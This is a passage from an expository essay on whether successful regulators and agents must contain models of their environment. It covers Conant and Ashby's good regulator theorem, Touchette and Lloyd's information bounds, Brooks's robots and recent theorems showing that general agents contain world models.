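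The regulator also needs information about the disturbance. Ashby pointed out that a regulator which observes only the outcome can never be perfect, because the steadier it holds the outcome, the less information the outcome carries about the disturbance. Animals partly avoid this problem. A cow's brain generates more heat when the blood cools, but in a stream of icy air the blood warms without cooling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

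### What a bit of information is worth

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a limit on what a controller can gain by looking before it acts. They measure disorder by entropy. If *X* is the state of the system before the controller acts, *X*′ the state afterwards and *C* the state of the controller, then

*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*′) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*).

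The left side is the entropy the controller removes. Δ*H*(open) is the most entropy it could remove without observing the state, and *I*(*X*; *C*) is the information it has about the state.

If the pointer is equally likely to be at any of the eight positions, its entropy is 3 bits. Turning the dial without measuring the pointer's position doesn't reduce the entropy, because the eight positions remain equally likely. A controller that measures which half of the dial the pointer is in gets 1 bit of information and can reduce the entropy to 2 bits. One that measures the exact position can reduce it to 0. The clamp removes all 3 bits without using any information about the position.

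One bit of information can let a controller remove more than one extra bit of disorder, so the common summary of this result, that it removes at most one, is slightly too strong. For example, suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four cups, and a controller can pull one of two levers. Lever A moves the ball from cup 2 to cup 1 and otherwise leaves it in place. Lever B moves it from cup 3 or 4 to cup 1, from cup 1 to cup 3, and from cup 2 to cup 4. Pulling either lever blindly removes half a bit of disorder. A controller that knows whether the ball is in the first two cups or the last two can always get it into cup 1, which removes 2 bits, or 1.5 more than it could remove without that one bit of information.

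The inequality still holds because Touchette and Lloyd, in a fuller paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define the open term as the most entropy that any action could remove from any starting distribution. Lever A removes one bit if the ball is in one of the first two cups, so the open term is one bit and the bound is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to convex cost functions in general.

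Touchette and Lloyd also simulated the control of a chaotic system, in which small errors grow. At one setting they grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average, so the controller must take in at least 0.59 bits per step to keep the system near its target. When the system comes close to the target, the controller adjusts one parameter in proportion to the remaining distance. The controller is tiny, storing only the target, the normal value of the parameter, the strength of the adjustment and the size of the zone in which it acts. The bound therefore concerns the flow of information about the present state, and even a regulator with a very small model may need that flow for as long as it runs.

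### What Conant and Ashby proved

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that regulating a system requires building a model of it. In their set-up, the system takes a state *S* with fixed probabilities, a regulator makes a response *R*, and the outcome *Z* depends only on *S* and *R*. A regulator is defined by its probability of making each response in each state, and it is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of *Z*.

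A greenhouse can serve as an example. Frosty, mild and hot days are equally common.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Open the vents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosty | right | too cold | too cold |
| Mild | too hot | right | right |
| Hot | too hot | too hot | right |

The first step of the proof is that in any one state, an optimal regulator uses only responses that lead to the same outcome. Suppose the regulator heats on three-quarters of frosty days, does nothing on the rest, and gets all other days right. The outcome is then right 11 times in 12 and too cold once, which gives an entropy of 0.41 bits. If the regulator always heats when there is frost, the entropy falls to 0. The same reasoning applies when no regulator can reach an entropy of 0. If a regulator produces two different outcomes in the same state, it could instead always produce whichever is more common overall. This would make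 the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which means the original regulator was not optimal.

The second step removes the remaining randomness. On mild days, doing nothing and opening the vents work equally well, so a regulator could choose between them at random and still be optimal. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to a given state of the system, which is all the theorem proves. In their words, the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

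### Where the proof falls short of the title

A fixed response to each state is a very weak kind of model. The clamp on the dial meets the definition because it responds to every disturbance in the same way, yet it contains no information about the disturbances. The set-up also lets the response depend directly on the true state, so the regulator does not have to infer it. The proof does not address what is inside the regulator, since a table, a rule and a detailed simulation of the greenhouse could all produce the same responses.

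The entropy criterion is odd too, because a greenhouse that is always frozen has an entropy of 0. Conant and Ashby began with a more natural one, that the outcome should belong to a set of good events. They chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish caught in a trawl.

They acknowledged some of these limits, writing that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex, and that one can make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definition of a model. But they still concluded that model-making was compulsory rather than optional, and that a brain which regulates well must learn by forming models of its environment. That conclusion needs a much richer notion of a model than the proof uses. Even so, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computers, is a recent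 example of the strong reading, accepting the theorem as showing that regulation requires an internal model.

Control theory does have a theorem about the inside of a regulator, the *internal model principle* (Francis and Wonham, 1976). A controller that cancels a whole class of disturbances exactly must contain a copy of the process that generates them, as Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator*.

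If a house loses heat steadily, a heater whose power is proportional to how far the room is below 20 degrees will let the room settle below 20, because it runs only while the room is too cold. A better controller keeps a running total of the shortfall and sets the power in proportion to that total. The power rises until the shortfall is gone, and the total then stays constant and holds the power at that level. This one stored number is the controller's model of a constant disturbance. For a disturbance that rises and falls regularly, the controller needs to contain an oscillator, which requires two stored numbers.

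The model required here is of the disturbance, not the house, and it can be very small. Only exact regulation requires it. An ordinary on/off thermostat has no running total, so the temperature swings around the target, which most households accept. The principle is strongest for linear systems, where effects add up in proportion to their causes. Ruffini notes that no equally general version exists for other systems.

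### Storing information before the task is known

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a two-stage repair of Conant and Ashby's theorem. In the first stage, the regulator sees only some evidence *X* about the state *S*. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* summarises his result: a regulator that achieves the best expected outcome without needless complexity responds in the same way to any two pieces of evidence that give the same probabilities for *S*. It behaves as if it had calculated those probabilities and then discarded the evidence.

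Wentworth's result covers regulators that maximise the expected value of the outcome, and the later generalisation covers those that minimise entropy. Entropy is harder to handle because the regulator cannot choose its best response to each piece of evidence separately. If a greenhouse is at 15 degrees every Monday and 25 degrees every Tuesday, its temperature has zero entropy on each day, but 1 bit when the two days are pooled. The proof uses the fact that a mixture of distributions has at least the average entropy of its parts, so choosing at random between two responses is never better than always making the better one. Both results concern only behaviour, a point stressed in the generalisation.

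Wentworth's second stage does reach the inside of the regulator, by changing the timing. The regulator sees the evidence *X* and stores something, *M*. Only later does it receive a second input, *Y*, which determines the task. It must then act on *M* and *Y* alone. Three conditions apply:

- The regulator acts optimally whatever the task turns out to be.
- *M* contains no more information than this requires.
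- The tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities for *S* call for different actions in at least one task.

Under these conditions, *M* must have exactly one value for each set of probabilities. If two sets shared a value, the regulator would act the same way for both in every task and fail in the one where they call for different actions. If one set had two values, *M* would contain a distinction that no task needs.

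In the grid town, suppose a bus driver and a taxi driver both inspect the streets in the morning and cannot look again. The bus driver always goes to the station and can ignore any closure that doesn't change the turns on the way there. The taxi driver may have to go from any junction to any other, so he needs to know whether each street is closed. His memory must therefore differ for any two different sets of closures.

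In this version, the size of the required model is the entropy of *M*, which measures information about the environment and is closely related to the statistical complexity described earlier. This measure does not favour the map over the full set of tables, since both carry the same information.

The conditions are demanding. An agent with memory to spare could keep all its evidence, so the second condition is plausible only where memory is scarce. The first condition matters even more. In the hundred-coin example, allowing a very small error removed the need for any memory, so a proof for perfect agents does not show how much memory a nearly perfect one needs. Later theorems, which recover a model from the choices of agents that succeed at many goals, allow for some failure.

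### Robots that look again

Wentworth's regulator needs a memory because it cannot look at its earlier data again. An agent that can observe the world whenever it needs to may store much less. The roboticist Rodney Brooks based a research programme on this idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. Many robots of the time used their sensors to build a model, planned a route in it and then moved. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that a robot does better to use the world as its own model.

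Brooks's robots ran several simple behaviours side by side, each connecting sensors to motors. In a robot called Allen, one behaviour moved it away from nearby obstacles, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted a light beam between the fingers, so the arm only had to place the fingers on either side of a can. The robot did not need a stored description of the can or a message from the arm to the hand.

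The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described even simpler machines in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments. One vehicle has a light sensor and a driven wheel on each side. Each sensor is wired to the wheel on the opposite side, which turns faster in brighter light. If a lamp stands to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel speeds up and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. It speeds up as it approaches, as if attacking. If each sensor is wired to the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away. If light slows the wheels instead, the vehicle either stops near the lamp or moves past it, again depending on the wiring. Given the parts, it takes 2 bits to specify which of these four behaviours a vehicle has.

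These machines are consistent with what Conant and Ashby proved. The vehicle responds in a fixed way to its sensor readings, which is all their definition requires. But the machines are good evidence against the stronger reading, that every successful regulator must contain something like a map.

These examples are weaker evidence about harder tasks, because a lamp is visible throughout the approach and a can is within reach when the hand closes. A robot that must return to a place it cannot see is in the same position as Wentworth's regulator. In Brooks's laboratory, Maja Matarić built a robot called Toto that could go back to a chosen landmark. As it explored, it stored walls and corridors and linked the neighbouring ones, which amounts to a map. Brooks's approach therefore reduces how much a robot must model in many tasks, but does not remove the need for a model.

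### The beliefs of a thermostat

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile such machines with the idea that every good regulator has a model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, they prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them correctly.

Each internal state of their agent determines an action, and each sensor reading moves the agent to its next state. The observer decides which combinations of agent and environment states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some collection of good combinations is closed, meaning that once agent and environment are in it, they never leave. The belief that goes with an internal state is the set of environment states that occur with it in this collection.

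For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The goal is to keep the room between 18 and 22 degrees. There is more than one closed collection, and the table gives the beliefs that follow from two of them.

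| Internal state | Belief, smaller collection | Belief, largest collection |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 19 or 20 degrees | 18 to 21 degrees |
| Heater off | 20 or 21 degrees | 19 to 22 degrees |

In the smaller collection, a thermostat whose heater is on "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. After one step of heating, the room must be at 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads at least 21, the room must be at 21. The heater turns off, and the new belief is that the room is at 20 or 21, which is less precise than the evidence allows but still includes the true temperature. Virgo and colleagues let an agent forget in this way, as long as its belief never rules out a state that is still possible. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when it has beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met.

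The theorem needs fewer assumptions than the internal model principle, and it applies to agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. However, the beliefs attributed to an agent depend partly on the observer's interpretation. For example, the two columns of the table describe the same thermostat, and neither is more correct.

Some of the models are also trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state. An observer can say that it believes the door is in an acceptable position, and this belief never changes. The other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose beliefs change with the evidence. Because the theorem covers both, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice to always start designing a regulator by building a model.

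### Does the interpretation have a size?

An agent cannot have more distinct beliefs than it has internal states, which limits how many beliefs an observer can attribute to a small agent. The thermostat has two states, so it has 1 bit of memory and at most two beliefs.

The size of the model an observer attributes to an agent does not indicate the size of the model the agent has. The observer's interpretation includes the rules by which the environment changes, and these can be arbitrarily complicated. A full account of the draughts, hinges and people acting on a door might take millions of bits, while the doorstop has 0 bits of memory. Braitenberg similarly warned that people who see only a machine's behaviour tend to imagine more complicated machinery than it has.

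Ruffini tries to measure the shared content directly, using Kolmogorov complexity. The measure is the number of bits that knowing the regulator saves in describing the world:

*M*(*W* : *R*) = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*).

Success is the amount Δ by which the regulator reduces the complexity of the world's output. For example, a room kept near 20 degrees produces a simpler temperature record than one whose temperature follows the weather. Ruffini proves that, if shorter programs are more probable, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(*M* − Δ). The paper concludes that *M* is very unlikely to be much smaller than Δ.

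This conclusion cannot be right in general. One counterexample is a player loaded with a million bits of patternless noise and a regulator that only presses the mute button. The output changes from noise to silence, so Δ is about a million bits. But the regulator is only a few bits long, and it cannot share more bits with the player than it contains. The bound on each pair still holds, because any particular recording of noise is extremely improbable, but there are so many possible recordings that their combined probability need not be small.

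Like the clamp on the dial, the mute button works because one action removes a great deal of disorder, whatever the details. Success alone therefore cannot show that a regulator is large. To find a lower limit on its memory, we have to examine the task and count the histories that require different actions even though the sensor readings are the same when the regulator acts.

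## Theorems about agents that succeed at many goals

Theorems about regulators, which have one fixed goal, allow for very small models. Wentworth's repair of the Conant-Ashby theorem uses many tasks to show that an agent must have a model inside it, but it assumes the agent never makes a mistake. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) allows mistakes. It proves that an observer can work out the transition probabilities of a competent agent's environment, to a known accuracy, by giving the agent different goals and seeing what it does. The agent's choices therefore contain a world model, even if nobody designed one into it.

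The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The grid town meets these conditions, even with a drawbridge that cars can cross only nine times in ten. The theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random.

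### Goals with many parts

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a list of such sub-goals that the agent must meet in order. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, written *n*. A goal can also consist of several alternative lists, in which case the agent succeeds by completing any one of them.

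Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to judge correctly whether it is more likely to succeed at the repair or at finding the engineer.

The *failure rate*, δ, is the proportion by which an agent's chance of reaching a goal falls short of the best possible chance. If the best possible agent succeeds with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds with probability 0.72. The theorem assumes that the failure rate is at most δ for every goal up to depth *n*. It assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

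### What a choice reveals

Suppose an observer does not know how often the drawbridge is down but can set goals for an agent that drives well. The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left now and then get across the bridge at most *k* times in ten attempts, or turn right now and then get across more than *k* times in ten attempts. Between attempts it may return to the bridge by any route.

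| *k* | Chance of at most *k* crossings | Chance of more than *k* crossings | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | right |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | right |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |

A perfect agent turns right for every *k* up to 8 and left from 9 onwards. The observer needs to see only the first turn. The switch at 9 shows that 9 is the median number of crossings, so the chance of getting across must be between 0.84 and 0.93. More attempts narrow the range. The observer recovers all the transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

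The agent cannot drive to the bridge, count how often it is down and then decide, because the first turn commits it. Brooks's robots looked when they needed information, but this agent must choose before there is anything to look at.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.1, it can pick the worse alternative only if that alternative is at least nine-tenths as likely to succeed as the better one. This never happens in the table, so the switch stays at 9. With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent may still turn right when *k* is 9, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, and this makes the observer's estimate less certain.

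### How accurate the model must be

If *P* is a true transition probability and *P̂* is the observer's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for trying the bridge and one for the result. The first turn adds one more, so a goal with 25 attempts has depth 51. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error at that depth is √(0.5 / (50 × 0.9)), or about 0.105.

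| Transition probability | Failure rate | Largest error at depth 51 | Largest error at depth 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

Ten times as many attempts reduce the error to about a third. The second row shows that even an agent that fails often reveals a good deal if its failure rate is no higher on long goals. Richens and colleagues point out that, for any failure rate below 1, the recovered model becomes as accurate as one likes if the goals are deep enough.

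But the model can miss rare events. In the third row, the possible error at depth 51 is twice the event's probability, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible and still meet the standard. An agent with shorter goals or a higher failure rate can have a sparser model that covers common transitions and leaves out rare ones.

The theorem limits the model's error but not its length. In the 100 × 100 town with no closures, the agent needs only the short rule for a complete grid, but the observer would recover from it the results of 40,000 combinations of junction and turn.

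### A test on agents with a known model

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. Each agent first watched between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then estimated the transition probabilities from them and planned with those estimates. The observer's program had access only to the agents' choices, not to their estimates. Each row of the table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities over ten agents.

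| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals help most when the agent has plenty of experience. With only 500 steps of experience, they hardly help, probably because most of the remaining error comes from the agent itself. The observer can only recover the model the agent acts on. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally by its own model, rather than in the true environment, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes.

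At every depth, all the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still gave a low average error when the average failure rate was low. This is good evidence that the method tolerates agents that do well at some goals and badly at others. It is much weaker evidence that competence requires a model, because the designers built a model into every agent they tested. The claim that an agent built without a model would have to acquire one depends on the proof.

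### Agents that care only about the next step

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit on the error. That could be a weakness of the proof, or it could mean that agents with such short goals do not need a model. Richens and colleagues settle this with a second theorem, which shows that even a perfect agent's behavior sets no limit on any single transition probability if the agent cares only about which state comes next.

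Such an agent has to know which action is best for reaching each set of states it might want to reach, but not how good that action is. If all the turns at a junction lead to the bridge with the same probability, every turn is optimal whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so the probability can't be inferred from the agent's choice. An agent with longer goals has to compare chains of events, which takes more than a ranking of single actions.

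### One reward instead of many goals

Most research on reinforcement learning gives an agent a single reward to maximise. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much information the optimal policy for one such reward carries about the environment. The reward depends on the state, and the agent maximises the reward's total or average over time. If the environment has *n* states (*n* here counts states, not sub-goals) and the agent has *m* actions, the optimal policy carries exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is 20 × 2.32, or about 46 bits.

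This is also the length of a table that lists one of *m* actions for each of *n* states. There are *m*^*n* such tables. The main step of the proof shows that each table is best in an equal share of all possible environments. Take an environment in which table A is best, and pick any other table B. Wherever the two tables list different actions, swap the effects of those actions. Table B now produces the behaviour that table A produced before, so B is best in the altered environment. The swap pairs each environment in which A is best with one in which B is best, so the two tables have equal shares.

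Ties between tables are so rare among all possible environments that they do not affect the result. Learning which table is best therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in *m*^*n*, which is *n* log₂ *m* bits of information. The result holds for any reward that is not the same in every state.

The environment's 20 states and 5 actions give it 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy's 46 bits average about a fortieth of a bit for each. An agent that is optimal for ten different rewards has ten policy tables, which together carry at most 464 bits. The either-or goals of Richens and colleagues determine all 1,900 probabilities to within a known error. An agent that succeeds at more goals must therefore model more of the environment, as long as the goals depend on different facts about it.

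The exact figure depends on the assumption that all sets of transition probabilities are equally likely, or at least that relabelling the actions does not change an environment's probability. Real environments are more orderly. In the small grid town, for example, north always leads north, which rules out most conceivable environments. With 16 junctions and four directions, the formula gives 32 bits, the length of the table of turns to the station. But the table can contain at most 24 bits of information about the town, because the only unknown is which of the 24 streets are open.

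The proof also covers only perfect agents that see the state, have no memory and never choose at random. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly perfect agent needs.

### Agents that choose at random or cannot see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that act partly at random. At the drawbridge, such an agent could toss a coin to decide its first turn. For any *k*, the chances of the two alternatives add up to 1, so the coin gives a success rate of 0.5, which is at least half the best possible rate. An agent that knows nothing about the bridge can therefore keep its failure rate on these goals at or below 0.5.

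For this reason, Cifuentes's theorem requires a failure rate below 0.5. Its guarantee is also weaker than the original theorem's. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest error is 0.19 instead of 0.105 at depth 51, and 0.046 instead of 0.033 at depth 501. The coin-tosser also shows how much the original theorem depends on excluding random choices. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has to reveal something about its environment only if it never chooses at random.

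Cifuentes then removes the assumption that the agent sees the state. The theorem still holds even if every junction looks the same, because the goals have no deadline. A lost agent can drive at random until it reaches the bridge, and its chance of getting across a given number of times is the same as if it had gone straight there. It may achieve the goal without noticing, and it needs knowledge only to choose its first turn.

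This extension depends as much on the goals as on the agents. The goals test whether an agent's choices reflect a probability, but not whether it can navigate. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if agents were penalized for taking too long. It does fail if the goals are defined only by what the agent observes. If every state looks the same to the agent, for example, such goals do not depend on the transition probabilities, so an optimal agent need not know them.

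The goals can also be much simpler. Written out in full, the either-or goal for ten attempts needs 1,024 lists, one for each acceptable order of successes and failures. For 25 attempts it needs about 34 million. Cifuentes proves that two lists are enough. The agent succeeds if it either turns left and then gets across *r* times in a row, or turns right and then finds the bridge up *s* times in a row.

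A perfect agent prefers 21 crossings in a row, which have a chance of 0.109, to finding the bridge up once, which has a chance of 0.1. It does not prefer 22 crossings, whose chance is 0.098. These two choices are enough to place the chance of getting across between 0.897 and 0.901. Richens and colleagues used goals of this kind in their experiment. Cifuentes shows that the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster for long goals than the 1/√*n* in the original formula. An agent therefore needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem suggests.

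### How demanding the standard is

A failure rate of 0.1 is hard to maintain over long goals because small shortfalls compound. An agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible at each of 100 sub-goals does only 37 per cent as well as possible at the whole goal. To keep its failure rate within 0.1 over 501 sub-goals, it could fall short by only about 0.02 per cent at each.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a general result of this kind for agents that choose without memory or randomness. Unless such an agent is perfect, no failure rate below 1 holds for all goals at every depth. This does not contradict Richens and colleagues, whose theorem sets a maximum depth. But it greatly weakens their remark that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if its goals are long enough, because an imperfect agent of this type cannot keep to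 any such rate as the goals get longer.

Lu and colleagues expect real agents to know some parts of their environment well and others badly, so they check one transition at a time. They give the agent goals whose success depends only on that transition, and certify it if the agent's choices agree with the transition's true probability. In a 625-state maze, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent fetched the key and reached the door by nearly optimal routes. When it had to use the pen and paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

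The check requires knowing the true probabilities or having good estimates of them, so it can audit a model but not discover one. This piecemeal approach is still closer to the idea of a required model than a guarantee over all goals is. An agent that only has to unlock a door needs to be right about the transitions on the way to the key and the door, but it can be wrong about the rest of the maze.

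Lu and colleagues also prove that an agent's model cannot be determined from poor performance. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour would be competent. An observer who only watches the agent therefore cannot tell whether it has a wrong model or plans badly.

### Information that an agent may not use

Other researchers have taken the theorem as proof that general agents need world models, for example in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model that predicts how an agent's environment will respond. They are right if "world model" means information that determines the transition probabilities. But the theorem does not show that an agent must store this information as a separate model, or that it must plan.

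The full set of tables in the grid town contains the whole map, yet an agent that uses it only looks up turns. Similarly, the chance of crossing the drawbridge may not be written anywhere in the agent and may exist only as a pattern in how the agent would respond to a long series of goals. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Researchers can learn how the agent stores the information only by examining its inner workings, as they do in tests on trained neural networks.

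The theorem also does not show that all the information is inside the agent. If signs at every junction gave the probability that the bridge is down, an agent that read them and did the arithmetic would pass every test without storing that probability. This is consistent with the theorem because a policy is a response to a state, and the state includes everything the agent can see.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a model of its environment, and they present this as an answer to Brooks. The signs show that an agent does not need to store the parts of a model that its environment displays. This exception is probably narrow, since few bridges have signs giving the chance that they will be down tomorrow. Where the environment does not display such facts, Richens and colleagues seem right that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning how its environment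 works.

### New environments instead of new goals

So far the goals have varied while the environment has stayed the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead give the agent one goal and change the environment. They prove that an agent that copes with enough changes must have learned what causes what.

Suppose the road over the bridge takes 10 minutes when clear and 30 minutes in a traffic jam, while a detour always takes 20. On 80 per cent of mornings there is a jam and a warning light is on. On the other mornings the road is clear and the light is off. The agent must choose its route before it can see the light or the traffic. The bridge takes 26 minutes on average, so the agent takes the detour.

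The council now announces that it will disable the light each morning with probability *q*. If the light causes the jam, because drivers brake when they see it, the chance of a jam falls to 0.8 × (1 − *q*). The bridge becomes the faster route once that chance is below 0.5, which happens when *q* is above 0.375. If the jam triggers the light, disabling the light doesn't change the chance of a jam, so the detour remains faster. An agent's switch to the bridge at 0.375 shows that the light causes the jam and how common jams are, since 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

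Richens and Everitt apply the same idea to the general case. They describe the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its causes. A change to the environment sets a variable to a certain value or alters it by a fixed rule, and may occur with any probability. An observer finds the probabilities at which the agent switches its decision. In almost all such environments, these switching points determine every arrow and every probability among the variables that affect the outcome, including variables the agent never observes.

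If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are wrong by a roughly proportional amount, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a nearly correct causal model can make nearly optimal decisions after any of these changes.

Their example of such an agent is a doctor who moves to a new ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients. To assess the patients' risks well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

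Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems together that an agent that has to cope with new environments needs to know more than one that only has to cope with new goals. While the light works normally, it and the jam occur together equally often whichever causes the other. An agent that meets only new goals in this unchanged town can plan perfectly with those frequencies, but one that must also cope with a disabled light has to know whether the light causes the jam or the jam causes the light. They add that the transition probabilities do contain some causal information, because they show what the agent's own actions bring about, but not which of two simultaneous changes causes the other.

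In the example, the extra knowledge is a single bit. It would have been useless to an agent with the same goal, a fast journey, whose environment never changed. The size of the model an agent needs therefore depends on how many situations require it to act differently, whether they differ in the goal or in the environment, and can't be determined from the number of goals alone.

The 2024 theorem assumes an agent that can handle changes to any variable, with any probability, which no real doctor can. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes must still know part of the causal network. Their proof also covers only decisions that do not change the conditions the outcome depends on. For example, one driver's choice of route does not cause the traffic jam, but most actions in a maze or a game change what happens next. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin,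 Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of such actions in 2025.

### When nobody tells the agent what has changed

In both theorems, the agent receives the goal or the change as an input. Yamin and colleagues study an agent that knows its goal but has to find out which environment it is in. It must store what it learns in memory, so their theorem is about the agent's memory rather than its whole policy.

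Suppose an agent reaches the same junction in two environments, and every good turn in one is a bad turn in the other. The agent sees the same junction and has the same goal in both, so, as in Wentworth's argument, if its memories were also the same, it would act the same way and be wrong in one of them. An agent that does well in both must therefore arrive with different memories in each.

The theorem also says how different they must be. If an agent always reaches the junction, a wrong turn there costs 1 unit of reward, and the agent loses at most 0.05 units on average, it can take the wrong turn at most 5 per cent of the time in each environment. On a scale where 0 means that the two sets of memories are identical and 1 means that they never overlap, the difference must then be at least 0.9. (This leaves out the discount that the theorem applies to later rewards.)

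The required memory can be very small, since one bit is enough to tell two environments apart. The agent only has to remember differences that affect what it should do. If the two environments differ only in the colour of their shop fronts, or if the same turn is good enough in both, the theorem requires no memory.

Yamin and colleagues built a small test called ForkWorld. A corridor forks into an upper arm and a lower arm, each leading to a different destination. In one version the controls work normally, and in the other "up" and "down" are swapped. Nothing in the corridor shows which version the agent is in, so it has to enter an arm and see which way it moves.

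Some agents used a recurrent network, a neural network that carries its internal activity from one step to the next. After training these agents, the researchers fitted a *probe*, a small program trained to identify from the network's internal activity which version of the world the agent was in. The table gives averages over eight training runs.

| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy of the probe on later visits to the fork |
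|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Remembers the last few steps | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, sees states and its own actions | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| No memory, told which version it is in | 1.00 | not reported |
| Recurrent network, told which version it is in | 0.78 | not reported |

On the first visit to the fork, the probe's accuracy was 0.48 for all of the first four agents, no better than chance, because they had no evidence yet. After the agents had tried an arm and come back, the probe could read the version almost perfectly from the three with memory but still not from the one without, as the theorem predicts.

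An agent that picked an arm at random and stuck to it would succeed half the time, so the score of 0.19 exaggerates how much the lack of memory hurts performance. Yamin and colleagues attribute the low score to training that pulled the agent in opposite directions, so it failed to commit to an arm at the fork. A lack of information also does not explain why the recurrent networks fell short of 1.00, since the one that was told the answer scored only 0.78. The two agents without memory give clearer evidence that the missing bit matters, because the one that received it from outside never failed and the other usually did.

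In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent's memory is enough to predict the value of every action for a set of simple one-step goals, a decoder can recover from it the probability of each next state, as far as those goals can distinguish them. In ForkWorld, a decoder that read the memory of the recurrent network trained on states alone was wrong about the next state at the fork 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common next state. For the agent without memory, the decoder did no better than guessing.

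This theorem is less surprising than the first, because its condition is close to its conclusion. A memory from which one can predict the results of every one-step test is already a model of the next step. The first theorem shows that an agent must remember something, assuming only that it does well.

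## Proofs of how much memory an explorer needs

In ForkWorld, one bit of memory was enough because the world had only two versions. A robot in an unknown network of streets faces many more possibilities, especially if all the junctions look alike. Computer scientists have worked out, to within a constant factor, how much memory it needs to visit every junction. If the streets are two-way, it needs far less memory than it would take to store a map.

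### A robot among identical junctions

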